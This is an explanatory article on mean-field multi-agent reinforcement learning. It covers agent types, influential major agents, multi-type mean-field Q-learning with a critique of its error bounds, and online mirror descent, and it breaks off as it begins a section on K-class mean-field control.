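# Mean-field multi-agent learning with agent types and influential (major) agents

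## What does a mean-field model assume about its agents?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It observes the results of its actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase that reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning places many agents in one environment, where each agent's actions affect the others. Cars on a road network and traders in a market are typical examples.

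Methods that track every agent separately work for a handful of agents but are impractical for thousands. Mean-field methods replace the individuals with their distribution, an approach physicists first used for large systems of identical particles. The model then describes how one typical agent interacts with that distribution. This assumes that the agents are alike and that no single agent has much influence on the rest. Researchers have relaxed these assumptions by sorting agents into types, each with its own distribution, and by modelling a few influential agents individually alongside the rest of the population.

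### One agent

The standard model of a single learner is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. A discount factor γ, usually below 1, makes early rewards count more than late ones by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away counts as about 0.35 now.

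The value function V(s) is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows its policy from then on. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the total it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. An agent with good estimates of the best policy's Q-function can act well without knowing how the environment works, because it only has to take the action with the largest Q.

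Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives an example small enough to do by hand. An agent stands in a corridor of three cells and tries to step left or right. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Entering the right-hand cell pays 1 and ends the task, nothing else pays, and γ is 0.9. For an agent in the middle cell that keeps trying to go right,

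V(middle) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V(middle),

which gives V(middle) = 0.8 / 0.82, or about 0.976. From the left-hand cell the value is about 0.857, since the reward is a step further off. In the middle cell, Q is 0.976 for "right" and only about 0.79 for "left", so the agent should go right. A table of all the Q-values for this problem has six entries, three states times two actions.

### Many agents

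When N agents share the corridor and can get in each other's way, the model becomes a stochastic game. Each agent has its own policy and reward function, and both its rewards and its next state can depend on what the others do. One agent's Q-function must therefore take the states and actions of all the agents as input. One agent has |S||A| combinations of state and action, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, so N agents have (|S||A|)^N. In the corridor that is 6 for one agent, 36 for two, about 60 million for ten and about 3.7 × 10^15 for twenty. *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2018) starts from the observation that learning the ordinary Q-function over joint actions is infeasible with many agents.

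A neural network can replace the table, which solves the storage problem. But as Carmona and Laurière point out in *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agents still have to explore joint actions and learn to coordinate, and the data and computation this takes can stay large as N grows.

From the point of view of any one agent, the other agents are part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán notes that using an ordinary single-agent algorithm on this basis is correct only while the others keep their policies fixed. When all the agents learn at the same time, each agent's environment keeps changing, and the convergence guarantees of single-agent learning no longer apply.

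### Replacing the crowd by its distribution

Suppose that an agent in the corridor doesn't care who stands where, only how many agents stand in each cell. Then a list of N positions contains far more than anyone needs. The useful part is the mean field μ, the distribution of the population over states:

μ(s) = (number of agents in state s) / N.

An agent's reward becomes r(s, a, μ) and its transition probabilities become P(s′ | s, a, μ), the same two functions for everyone. Ten agents in three cells have 59,049 possible joint positions but only 66 possible distributions. For a hundred agents the figures are about 5 × 10^47 and 5,151. In the limit of infinitely many agents, μ can be any probability distribution over the three cells, and N drops out of the size of the problem altogether. One representative agent and one distribution remain. (Some methods average actions instead of states, such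 as the mean-field Q-learning of Yang and colleagues. Garrido-Merchán classes that as a modelling choice and not as a limit theorem.)

Laurière (2025), in *An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games*, names the two assumptions behind this step. Homogeneity means that all agents have the same dynamics and the same costs or rewards. Anonymity means that an agent reacts to the others only through their distribution, so swapping any two of the others does not affect it. For example, a driver in such a model responds to how crowded the road is, regardless of which particular cars are on it.

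Carmona and Laurière add a third condition, weak coupling, which requires any single agent's influence to be small. Anonymity mostly ensures this, since one agent changes μ by at most about 1/N, but a small change in μ must also have a small effect. If everyone gets a bonus the moment more than half the agents stand in the right-hand cell, one agent's move can decide whether thousands of others receive it. Theorists rule this out with a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast rewards and transitions may change as the mean field changes.

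### Game or control

With many agents, there are two sensible choices for whose reward the policy should maximise. In mean-field control, the cooperative problem, a planner chooses one policy for the whole population to maximise a common objective, usually the average reward. In a mean-field game, each agent maximises its own reward, and the solution is an equilibrium.

Mean-field games take their equilibrium concept from ordinary game theory. A best response is a policy that maximises one agent's reward while all other policies stay fixed. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent gains by changing its policy alone, and in an ε-Nash equilibrium, no agent gains more than ε by doing so. In a mean-field game equilibrium, the policy is a best response to μ, and μ is the distribution that arises when every agent follows that policy. Laurière calls these two requirements optimality and consistency.

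A two-road example in Garrido-Merchán shows how much the outcome of selfish choices can differ from the one a planner would choose. It is a static game as defined in *Learning in Mean Field Games* (Laurière, Perrin and colleagues, 2022), where each agent chooses once and its reward depends on its own choice and on the share of the population choosing each option. Drivers choose between a short road, which takes m hours when a fraction m of all drivers use it, and a long road, which always takes one hour. The short road is quicker whenever m is below 1, so selfish drivers keep moving to it. At the only equilibrium, everyone uses the short road and takes an hour. A planner would minimise the average time, m × m + (1 − m) × 1, by sending half the drivers each way, for an average of 45 minutes.

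Selfish drivers don't stay at the planner's solution because each can shorten their own trip by leaving it. Suppose every driver follows the solution by flipping a coin between the roads. The average trip takes 45 minutes, but a driver who always takes the short road needs only 30. This 15-minute gain is the exploitability of the coin-flipping policy, the amount that one agent can gain by switching to a best response while the others keep their policies. At the selfish outcome, exploitability is zero. *Risk-averse mean field games* (2023) notes that a set of policies is an ε-Nash equilibrium precisely when no agent's exploitability exceeds ε. Learning algorithms rarely reach an exact equilibrium, so exploitability is the usual measure of how far off they are.

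### Why the approximation works, and how well

Real populations are finite, so a mean-field solution is an approximation in practice. A result called propagation of chaos, where "chaos" means independence, justifies this approximation. Suppose the agents start out independent. They interact only through their distribution, which hardly fluctuates when the number of independent agents, N, is large. Each agent therefore responds to a nearly deterministic quantity, so the agents are still nearly independent after one step, and the same reasoning applies to the next step. As N grows, the dependence between any two agents fades and the empirical distribution approaches its limit.

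The approximation error typically shrinks like 1/√N, where N is the number of agents, so a hundred times as many agents make the error ten times smaller. Carmona and Laurière give this rate for the difference between a policy's value in the N-agent problem and its value in the limit, when states and actions are finite in number, no shock hits all agents at once, and some regularity conditions hold. They caution that the rate depends on what one measures, and that for whole distributions it generally depends on the dimension of the state. In games the rate applies to ε, the most any agent can gain by deviating when all the others follow the equilibrium policy. If all N agents play the mean-field equilibrium policy, ε is at most of order 1/√N under Lipschitz conditions.

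The error bound is of order 1/√N for N agents, with a constant that differs from problem to problem. Leaving out the constant, Garrido-Merchán gets 0.316 for ten agents, 0.1 for a hundred and 0.01 for ten thousand, and notes that the usual test problems in multi-agent learning have between two and twenty-five agents. At that size the bound is about as large as the whole range of payoffs, so a mean-field method may still do well, but no theorem guarantees it.

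### Drivers and a bridge

If each of N drivers independently picks road A with probability 0.5, the share of drivers on A averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5/√N. A mean-field model replaces the share with 0.5, so it is typically off by 5 percentage points for 100 drivers and by 0.5 points for 10,000.

Now an operator opens or closes a bridge on road A every morning, with equal chance. When the bridge is open, each driver picks A with probability 0.8. When it is closed, the probability is 0.2, since a few drivers reach A by a detour. The share of drivers on A still averages 0.5, but its variance is now 0.09 + 0.16/N. The 0.16/N comes from the drivers' choices and vanishes as N grows, but the 0.09 comes from the operator and doesn't depend on N.

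| Drivers | Standard deviation of the share on A, no bridge | With the bridge | With the bridge, once its position is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.303 | 0.040 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.300 | 0.004 |

The share varies by about 0.3 however many drivers there are, so predictions based on the average share can be wrong. Suppose the travel time on each road, in hours, equals the share of drivers on it. A model that uses the average share of 0.5 predicts an average trip of 30 minutes, but the true average is about 41 minutes every day, whether the bridge is open or closed.

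The drivers are still alike, and each still has a weight of 1/N, but they are no longer independent. If one driver is on A, the bridge is probably open, and then most of the others are on A too. As the last column of the table suggests, the 1/√N behaviour returns if the model includes the bridge's position as a separate variable and sets the mean field to 0.8 when the bridge is open and 0.2 when it is closed.

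If storms closed the bridge at random, this would be common noise, which is randomness that affects all agents at once and keeps the mean field random however large N is. An operator differs from common noise because an operator can watch the traffic and choose actions to achieve a goal. *Major-Minor Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cui, Fabian and colleagues, 2024) uses traffic lights as an example of something that a model containing only the distribution of cars cannot represent. It calls such a participant a major agent, which the model represents individually because its influence does not shrink as the population grows. The many others, which affect the system only through the mean field, are minor agents. Common noise is then a special case of a major agent, one with no actions to choose.

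The assumption can also fail without an operator if the agents differ in kind. Suppose the bridge is gone again, and half the vehicles are cars, which pick A with probability 0.9, while half are lorries, which pick it with probability 0.1. The share on A is still 0.5 on average, and it fluctuates even less than before, by 0.3/√N, so everything looks fine by the table's standard. But about 90% of the lorries are on B, and if a lorry slows traffic more than a car does, B is the slower road. You can't see this from the overall share, and neither type of driver behaves like the "typical driver", who picks A half the time.

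Here the averages still converge, but the model has too few of them. The remedy is to sort the agents into types, groups that share a reward function, dynamics and policy, and to give each type its own mean field, such as one share for cars and another for lorries. Homogeneity and anonymity then have to hold only within a type. For infinite populations, Laurière observes that including an agent's type in its state turns the model back into an ordinary mean-field game. This works less well with finitely many agents, because each type has a fixed number of members, and the average over a type with only five members is a poor approximation of a mean field.

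Types represent differences in kind between agents, and major agents represent individual agents whose influence is not negligible. A road network with lorries and a bridge needs both, because sorting the drivers into more types does not stop the operator from moving the share by 0.3, and adding the operator to the model still leaves lorries treated as cars.

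## How do agents learn when each type has its own average?

Cars and lorries each need their own average. The most direct approach is to extend an algorithm that learns with a single average so that it uses several. The usual choice is mean-field Q-learning, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2018. It averages actions, so a driver using it would track what nearby drivers are doing, whereas the distribution μ describes which states they are in.

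### One average for everyone

Take one agent with n neighbours. It chooses action a, and the neighbours choose b₁ to bₙ. The ordinary Q-function needs the whole list as input, so Yang and colleagues assume that it breaks up into pairs:

Q(s, a, b₁, …, bₙ) = (1/n) × Σᵢ Q(s, a, bᵢ).

To average the neighbours' actions, the method represents each one as a one-hot vector, with a 1 for the chosen action and 0 elsewhere. If the actions are left, stay and right, "left" is (1, 0, 0). The mean action b̄ is the average of these vectors, so b̄ = (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) means that a quarter of the neighbours went left, half stayed and a quarter went right.

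Let δᵢ = bᵢ − b̄ be neighbour i's deviation from the mean action. A Taylor expansion, which describes a smooth function near a point by its slope and curvature, gives

Q(s, a, bᵢ) = Q(s, a, b̄) + ∇Q · δᵢ + ½ δᵢ · Hᵢ · δᵢ,

where ∇Q is the slope at b̄ and Hᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives at some point between b̄ and bᵢ. The next step is to average this over the neighbours. Deviations from an average always add up to zero, so the slope terms cancel. That leaves Q(s, a, b̄) plus an average of curvature terms, and the method drops the curvature.

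With discrete actions, all the error in the mean-field approximation comes from the pairwise assumption. The pairwise Q-function is defined only at one-hot action vectors, so we can interpolate linearly between them, and replacing the neighbours' actions with their mean then adds no error. For example, if a quarter of the neighbours go left, the exact average contains Q(s, a, left) with weight 0.25. The pairwise assumption does rule out cases where neighbours matter jointly, such as a target that dies only if five agents hit it in the same step. In practice, a neural network takes the mean action b̄ as input and can learn any function of it, including "attack if more than half of the others attack", so the trained method can do more than its derivation covers. But it can't represent anything that depends on which neighbour did what.

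Learning then works as in ordinary Q-learning. After each step the agent moves its old estimate a little towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the next state:

Q(s, a, b̄) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a, b̄) + α [r + γ v(s′)].

Here α is the learning rate and v(s′) is the agent's expected Q-value in the next state under the current policies. The agent chooses actions with a Boltzmann policy, which picks a with probability proportional to exp(β Q(s, a, b̄)). The larger β is, the more often the agent picks the action with the highest Q-value instead of trying others. Physicists call 1/β the temperature.

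Each agent's policy depends on the mean action, which in turn depends on every agent's policy. The algorithm handles this circular dependency by letting the agents react to the previous mean action, computing a new mean from their choices, and repeating. In the original method, the agents observe the mean action. According to the review *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), a 2021 follow-up predicts it instead.

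Yang and colleagues illustrate the update with nine agents on a 3 × 3 grid that wraps around at the edges. Each agent points up or down and receives a reward of −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 when 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 of its neighbours point the same way. A table over the agent's own action and those of its four neighbours would have 32 entries, but using the neighbours' mean action reduces this to ten, one for each combination of two actions and five possible averages. With α = 0.1, a reward of 2 changes an entry of 0.82 to 0.82 + 0.1 × (2 − 0.82), or about 0.94.

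In larger tests, a neural network replaces the table. In one test, each agent picks a number from 0 to 9, and the team's score peaks when the numbers add up to about 445. With 100 agents every method did well, but with 500 and 1,000 only the mean-field methods learned anything. In another test, two teams of 64 agents fought on a grid. Mean-field Q-learning beat independent Q-learning, in which agents ignore what the others do, and the ranking was the same with 8, 144 and 256 agents per team. But mean-field actor-critic, a variant that trains a separate network for the policy, did worse than independent Q-learning.

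### One average per type

If half of an agent's neighbours in a battle are attacking, it matters whether they are allies or enemies, but a single average action doesn't distinguish the two. *Multi Type Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Poupart and colleagues, 2020) therefore sorts the neighbours into K types and keeps a mean action for each.

The derivation has the same shape as before. Instead of pairs, it assumes that the Q-function splits into X groups, each with one neighbour of every type:

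Q(s, a, all neighbours) = (1/X) × Σᵢ Q(s, a, b₁ᵢ, …, b_Kᵢ),

where b_kᵢ is the action of the type-k member of group i. If the types differ in size, inactive placeholder agents fill the gaps. Nobody has to form these groups in practice, as they exist only for the proof. The Taylor expansion now runs around all K mean actions at once, with the K deviations in a group stacked into one long vector δᵢ. Within each type the deviations still add up to zero, so the slope terms cancel again. Dropping the curvature leaves

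Q(s, a, all neighbours) ≈ Q(s, a, b̄₁, …, b̄_K).

The update rule and the policy stay the same except that K averages replace the single average. Yang and colleagues put a minus sign in front of β in the policy, which would favour the worst actions if β were positive, whereas Subramanian and colleagues use a plus in their multi-type policy. With D actions, the network takes K × D numbers about the neighbours, however many there are.

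Subramanian and colleagues work through a small example in which one average isn't enough. An agent with four neighbours spins up or down. Its reward is 2 if it spins the same way as both its left and top neighbours, and −2 if it spins the same way as both its right and bottom neighbours. If both conditions hold, it gets −2. In the first two rounds, left and top spin up while right and bottom spin down, so "up" is correct. In the third round all four have flipped, so "down" is correct. Q-values start at 0, α is 0.1, and there is no next state.

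| Round | Correct move | One average: Q(up), Q(down) | Move | Two averages: Q(up), Q(down) | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up | 0.2, −0.2 | up | 0.2, −0.2 | up |
| 2 | up | 0.38, −0.38 | up | 0.38, −0.38 | up |
| 3 | down | 0.142, −0.142 | up (wrong) | −0.2, 0.2 | down |

Two of the four neighbours spin up in every round, so an agent that uses one average for all four sees the same situation each time. In round 3 it updates the same entry as in earlier rounds, and the new value, 0.38 + 0.1 × (−2 − 0.38) = 0.142, is still positive. If the agent uses one average for the left and top neighbours and another for the right and bottom, round 3 is a new situation with its own entries.

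The example is a bit generous because it updates the values of both actions before the agent moves, so the agent effectively knows the rewards in advance. If it had to move first, the agent with two averages would have no basis for choosing in round 3, where its entries would still be zero, but it would learn from that round and be right the next time. The agent with one average would never learn this. If the three rounds repeat forever, its Q-value for "up" settles into a cycle that never falls below about 0.52, so it keeps choosing "up" and is wrong every third round.

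### What the error bound proves

Subramanian and colleagues bound the approximation error by ½Lε, where L measures how sharply the Q-function can curve and ε is a bound on the average length of the stacked deviations. They also argue that adding types makes the average deviation smaller. Both the error bound and the argument about types have problems.

Each dropped term has the form δ · H · δ and is at most L‖δ‖², where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. The proof uses L‖δ‖ instead, which is still a valid bound when ‖δ‖ is at most 1, because squaring then doesn't increase it. But δ stacks the deviations of K agents, so its length can easily exceed 1. Suppose there are three types, and in each type half the agents take one action and half another. One agent's deviation has length 0.71, and three stacked together have length 1.22, which squares to 1.5. If the Q-function has curvature L in every direction,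 the error is ½L × 1.5 = 0.75L, while the theorem's bound is 0.61L. This Q-function is contrived, but it disproves the theorem as stated.

Yang and colleagues make the same mistake in their appendix, but it doesn't affect their result. They write the length of δ but compute its square, so they correctly conclude that each dropped term lies between −2M and 2M for a Q-function with curvature at most M.

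The argument for adding types compares two upper bounds on the average deviation. If one average covers two types, the bound contains the spread within each type plus the distance from each type's mean to the overall mean. Giving each type its own average removes those distances, so the bound is smaller. The deviation itself may not be smaller, and splitting a population can even increase it. For example, suppose that of twelve neighbours, one goes left, ten stay and one goes right.

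| Grouping | Total squared deviation | Total deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One type: 1 left, 10 stay, 1 right | 3.50 | 4.52 |
| Two types: 1 left and 5 stay; 5 stay and 1 right | 3.33 | 4.71 |

The mean of a group is the point with the smallest total squared distance to its members, so splitting the group and giving each part its own mean can never raise that total. A split can raise the total plain distance, because the mean does not always minimize it. In the example, each smaller group's mean is further from "stay" than the whole group's mean is. The split therefore increases the combined distance for the ten agents who stay by more than it reduces it for the other two.

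Replacing lengths by their squares would therefore repair both steps, but the argument about adding types would still average over single agents, while the error bound averages over groups of K agents. When every type divides evenly between two actions, the deviation per agent is 0.71 for any number of types, but the stacked deviation grows like √(K/2). L can also change with K, because it belongs to a function that takes K averages as inputs. So the theorems don't establish that more types mean a smaller error, though that's still a sensible expectation if the types behave differently.

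Subramanian and colleagues write that adding types carries no risk of overfitting, because with one type per agent the method recovers the exact multi-agent Q-function. It does, but nobody can learn that function when there are many agents. Carmona and Laurière list the amount of data each type needs among the questions that multiple types raise for learning, and an average over only a few agents is noisy.

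### Whether the learning converges

Yang and colleagues prove that their algorithm's Q-values converge to those of a Nash equilibrium. Subramanian and colleagues prove that, with types, the Q-values end up within a bounded distance of the equilibrium values. That distance depends on ½Lε, so the error above carries over to the learned Q-values.

The proofs rest on a strong assumption about stage games. A stage game is the one-shot game in a given state whose payoffs are the agents' current Q-values, so it changes whenever the Q-values do. In every stage game during training, the equilibrium must be either the best possible outcome for all agents at once, as when everybody only wants to agree, or a saddle point. At a saddle point, no agent gains by deviating and no agent loses if the others deviate, as in a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

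In many ordinary games, an equilibrium is neither the best outcome for everyone nor a saddle point. Suppose two friends want to meet, but each prefers a different café. Whichever café they choose, one of them would have been happier if they had met at the other, so it isn't the best outcome for both. Each is also worse off if the other doesn't turn up, so it isn't a saddle point. A battle between four teams also mixes cooperation and conflict, and nobody can check every stage game of a training run in advance. Yang and colleagues call the assumption that excludes such games strong, and report that their algorithm converges in practice without it. The theorem therefore doesn't explain those results.

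The conditions also conflict on temperature. For the mean action to settle, each round of reactions has to bring the policies closer together. Yang and colleagues' main text says that this happens at a low enough temperature, but the proof in their appendix requires the temperature to be above half the Lipschitz constant of Q, which limits how fast Q can change. Another condition of the same theorem lets the temperature fall to zero so that the agents end up choosing their best actions. At low temperatures, the reactions may never settle. For example, drivers who all respond to yesterday's traffic by taking whichever road was emptier will fill that road today and the other one tomorrow.

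### Known and unknown types

If the types are known, as with teams in a game, each agent in multi-type mean-field Q-learning goes through the following loop:

1. Sort the neighbours by type and compute a mean action for each type.
2. Choose an action with the Boltzmann policy, given those averages.
3. Store the state, actions, rewards, next state and averages in a memory of past steps.
4. Draw a random batch from that memory and adjust the Q-network so that its estimates move towards r + γv(s′).

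A slowly updated copy of the network computes v(s′), which is standard practice in deep Q-learning and keeps the target from shifting too quickly.

If the types are unknown, Subramanian and colleagues infer them from behaviour with K-means clustering. K-means places K centres, then repeatedly assigns each agent to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its members until the groups stop changing. The agents start with random types, and after every step the algorithm clusters them by their most recent actions and reassigns their types. K-means is designed to minimise total squared deviation, which is the kind of quantity that a corrected error bound would contain, but it works on action histories, while the bound concerns current actions.

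Clustering groups agents with different goals together if they act alike, and someone still has to choose the number of clusters, K. The cluster numbering is also arbitrary, so the group that was type 1 at one step can be type 2 at the next, which would swap two inputs of the Q-network. The published pseudocode has no step to prevent this.

### What the experiments show

Subramanian and colleagues tested the method in three games on MAgent, which simulates large numbers of agents on a grid. They compared it with mean-field Q-learning, mean-field actor-critic and independent Q-learning. Each algorithm first trained for 2,000 episodes against copies of itself, and then the trained teams played each other. The researchers repeated everything 50 times and report averages, but warn that the variance between individual runs can be quite large.

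In the first game, four teams of 72 agents fight for 500 steps, and the team with the most survivors wins. Each team earns the most for killing members of one particular team. Team A earns 100 for killing a member of team D, 90 for team C and 80 for team B. Team D earns the most for killing members of C, C for B, and B for A. The multi-type method won 60% of the 1,000 face-off games, where four equal teams would win about 25% each. It had no advantage during roughly the first 100 training episodes, when all agents were still exploring and their strategies hardly differed.

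The 60% is hard to interpret because each algorithm always played the same team. The multi-type method had team A, independent Q-learning B, mean-field Q-learning C and mean-field actor-critic D. So the multi-type method earned its highest rewards for hunting the team of mean-field actor-critic, which had done worst in training and never reached a positive total reward. Rotating the algorithms through the teams would have shown how much this mattered. The training curves don't have this problem, because each algorithm played against copies of itself. The multi-type method also learned fastest and earned the most in training.

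The second game adds food, which is worth 80 points to whoever captures it. The multi-type method converged after about 1,500 episodes and again won the face-off. The other methods converged after about 1,800 episodes.

The third game is predator and prey, where the types are hidden and the method has to infer them with K-means. There are two groups of 45 predators, which are slower but can attack at a distance, and two groups of 90 prey, which are faster but can't attack at a distance. This time the algorithms rotated, with a new assignment every 200 games over 800 games. The multi-type method still won more games than the others, but a smaller share than before. During the first 600 training episodes it did no better than the others and sometimes worse. It converged after about 1,300 episodes and the others after about 1,700.

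The predator-prey result is more convincing, because of the rotation and because the agents weren't told each other's types. But it's an easy case for clustering, since predators mostly attack and prey mostly move, which makes their action histories very different. Types with subtler differences, such as two groups of predators that prefer different prey, would be a harder test.

### Newer ways of grouping

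Several recent methods try to find better groups or to do without them. *Bi-level Mean Field* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) criticises multi-type methods for relying on prior knowledge of the groups and for ignoring the actions of other groups. The first criticism applies to the version of Subramanian and colleagues' method with known types, but not to the K-means version, which needs only the number of types. The second doesn't apply to their method, because its Q-function takes the mean action of every type as input.

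Their own method changes two things. First, it clusters learned descriptions of the agents instead of raw action histories. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short random code, encodes each agent's states, observations and actions. It learns to reconstruct them and to predict the value of the next state. K-means regroups the agents by their codes at regular intervals. Second, the Q-function takes only two averages, however many groups there are: the mean action of the agent's own group and a weighted mean over all the other groups. An attention mechanism sets the weights by learning how relevant each group is to another.

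This keeps the input small, but it merges the other groups again. In the four-team battle, team A's agents would see one blended enemy, and only the weights could distinguish a favourite opponent from the rest. Zheng and colleagues report better results than earlier methods with a moderate amount of computation. Their error bound is a fixed interval from −2M to 2M for a Q-function with curvature M. This is the same as for a single average, so the bound doesn't show any benefit from grouping.

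*Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) weights neighbours individually instead of grouping them by type. Each agent computes a policy from the plain average, estimates the causal effect of every neighbour, averages again using those effects as weights, and recomputes its policy. The paper compares this with attention weights, which tend to favour nearby agents because their observations are similar, whether or not they matter. The method requires a separate calculation for every neighbour at every step, which averaging was partly meant to avoid.

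*Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2025) defines five kinds of heterogeneity and a way to measure the distance between two agents. It uses this measure to decide which agents should share network parameters during training. These groups serve a different purpose from agent types in mean-field learning, where each type's mean action determines what an agent knows about the others.

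Recent work still uses simple solutions when the teams are known. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) is a method for learning from recorded data with thousands of agents. In the battle game, it computes the mean field over an agent's own team only and treats the distribution of the opposing team as a fixed input. Each team's problem is then an ordinary mean-field problem with identical agents.

### Types as competing populations

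Multi-type Q-learning tracks the average action of each type. Huang, He and Krause (2024) point out in *Model-Based RL for Mean-Field Games…* that its transitions depend on the distribution of actions instead of states, so an agent gets information about where the others are only through its own observation. A multi-population mean-field game tracks the state distribution of each population.

*Scaling up Mean Field Games with Online Mirror Descent* (Perolat, Perrin and colleagues, 2021) defines a game with K populations, each with infinitely many agents, that lasts a fixed number of steps. An agent of population k starts in a state drawn from its population's initial distribution and follows the policy π_k. In state s it takes action a, moves to s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and receives the reward r_k(s, a, μ₁, …, μ_K), where μ₁, …, μ_K are the distributions of the K populations. Each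 population can have its own reward function. All the agents in a population use the same policy, so π_k determines how μ_k evolves.

The equilibrium is defined as it is for one population, except that each π_k must be a best response to the distributions that all K policies produce. Each agent competes for itself, even against members of its own population.

In this model, populations affect each other's rewards but not each other's movements. For example, foxes can make a field unattractive to hens but can't block their way to it. Cont and Hu (2025), in *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games*, use a broader definition in which transitions can also depend on the states and actions of all the populations.

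The two papers also measure exploitability differently. Perolat and colleagues add up what an agent of each population could gain by deviating, so all populations count equally. Cont and Hu weight each population by its share of the agents. If each member of a population with 1% of the agents could gain 10, and nobody else could gain anything, the sum is 10 and the weighted average is 0.1. The weighted average can therefore be low even when a small group has a strong reason to deviate, and Cont and Hu warn that a weighted average of ε doesn't imply an ε-Nash equilibrium.

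Putting an agent's type into its state turns a game with several types into a game with one population. Huang and colleagues show that this merged game must forbid agents to take actions that belong to another type. They also show that with K equally weighted types, an ε-equilibrium of the merged game is only a Kε-equilibrium of the original, because a gain available to just one type is divided by K in the average. Their upper bound on the number of trajectories needed to learn an equilibrium contains a factor of K².

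*Mean-Field Systems with Heterogeneous Subteams* (2026) studies cooperative teams in which several types of agents minimise one common cost. It proves that a large team can perform nearly optimally when all agents of a type use the same policy and act independently of each other, provided that every agent knows the distribution of every type.

### Online mirror descent

One way to find an equilibrium is to compute a best response to the current distributions, have every agent adopt it, and repeat, but this can cycle without settling, as with the drivers who respond to yesterday's traffic. Fictitious play reduces this cycling by responding to the average of all past distributions. Perolat and colleagues extend it to several populations and prove that, in an idealised version with continuous time t, exploitability shrinks at least as fast as 1/t. However, fictitious play requires an exact best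 response in every round and must store the averaged policies and distributions.

Online mirror descent, the method Perolat and colleagues propose instead, never computes a best response. It keeps a running score y_k(s, a) for each population, state, action and time step, starting at zero, and each iteration has three parts:

1. Run the current policies forward in time to get the distributions of all the populations.
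2. Holding those distributions fixed, work backwards from the last step to compute the Q-values of each population's current policy.
3. Add α times the Q-values to the scores, and set each policy to the softmax of its scores, which gives action a a probability proportional to exp(y_k(s, a)).

An action's score is the sum of all its past Q-values, so one bad iteration doesn't overturn what came before.

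Cars and lorries give a small example. Half the vehicles are cars and half are lorries, and each driver chooses once between a short road and a long one. The short road takes m hours, where m is the share of all vehicles on it. The long road takes a car one hour and a lorry only 0.6 hours, because lorries have their own lane there. At the equilibrium all cars and a fifth of the lorries take the short road. Then m is 0.6, so lorries have no reason to switch, and cars are better off where they are. With α = 1 and travel time as a negative reward, the method proceeds like this:

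| Updates | Cars on the short road | Lorries on the short road | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 62% | 52% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 72% | 53% | 0.62 |
| 5 | 88% | 49% | 0.69 |
| 10 | 97% | 39% | 0.68 |
| Equilibrium | 100% | 20% | 0.60 |

The lorries shift towards the short road at first, while it's still quick, then shift away once the cars have filled it. At the start, a car driver could save 15 minutes by switching to a best response and a lorry driver could save 3, for a total exploitability of 18 minutes. After ten updates, the total is about 2.4 minutes.

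Perolat and colleagues prove convergence under a condition called monotonicity, which roughly requires that agents dislike crowds. When the populations shift from one arrangement to another, the places that gain agents must on the whole become less rewarding. Populations may have opposed interests as long as these cancel. For example, if a fox gains from meeting a hen exactly what the hen loses, the two terms add up to zero, leaving only the aversion to crowds within each population.

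Monotonicity can easily fail when types contribute differently to congestion. Suppose a lorry slows the short road twice as much as a car does. If many cars move onto the short road and a somewhat smaller number of lorries leave it, the road has more vehicles but less congestion. It therefore becomes more attractive as the number of vehicles rises, which violates monotonicity. Doubling the lorries' rewards restores monotonicity without changing what any driver would choose. In online mirror descent, this is the same as doubling the lorries' learning rate. A game that fails the condition may therefore only need its rewards rescaled.

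The convergence proof for online mirror descent covers a continuous-time version of the algorithm and gives no rate. The discrete version that people run is supported only by experiments, though these are extensive. In the multi-population test, populations chase each other in a cycle, as in a children's game where hens hunt snakes, snakes hunt foxes and foxes hunt hens. With four populations that each started in a corner of a grid, online mirror descent reached a lower exploitability than fictitious play. It also performed well on different maps, including one with a penalty zone in the middle. The largest version had 800 million combinations of position, time step and population. Online mirror descent needed 73 GB of memory for it, while fictitious play needed 146 GB because it stores about twice as many numbers.

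At that size the method still uses the exact transition probabilities and visits every state in each iteration, so it solves a known game and doesn't learn from experience. Its policies also depend only on an agent's own state and the time, so they fit only one starting distribution and must be recomputed if the hens start in a different corner.

*Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games with Common Noise* (Wu, Lauriere and colleagues, 2025) addresses both limits with deep reinforcement learning. Its policies depend on the population's distribution, so a single policy can work for many starting distributions and react when common noise moves the whole population. The algorithm doesn't need to average past policies or store a history of samples. In seven standard test problems, it converged better than a deep-learning version of fictitious play that also learns population-dependent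 policies.

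## How accurate is it to treat each type as infinitely large?

A model with one mean field per type treats every type as if it had infinitely many members, but real types can be small. A ride-hailing service, for example, may run a thousand ordinary cars and only ten vans. Mondal, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Approximation of Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use ride-hailing as their motivating example and calculate how much accuracy the approximation loses when all the agents work towards a common goal.

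### K-class mean-field control

In this model, N agents fall into K types, with N_k agents in type k. An agent's reward and next state depend on its own state and action and on how all the agents are distributed over states and actions. Agents of type k share a policy π_k, which determines an agent's action from its own state and the current distribution, so every agent has to know how all the types are distributed. The objective is the discounted reward, averaged over all N agents.

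Now let every type grow without limit. Let μ_t(s, k) be the share of all agents that belong to type k and are in state s at time t, and let ν_t be the matching distribution over actions. The distribution then evolves without any randomness:

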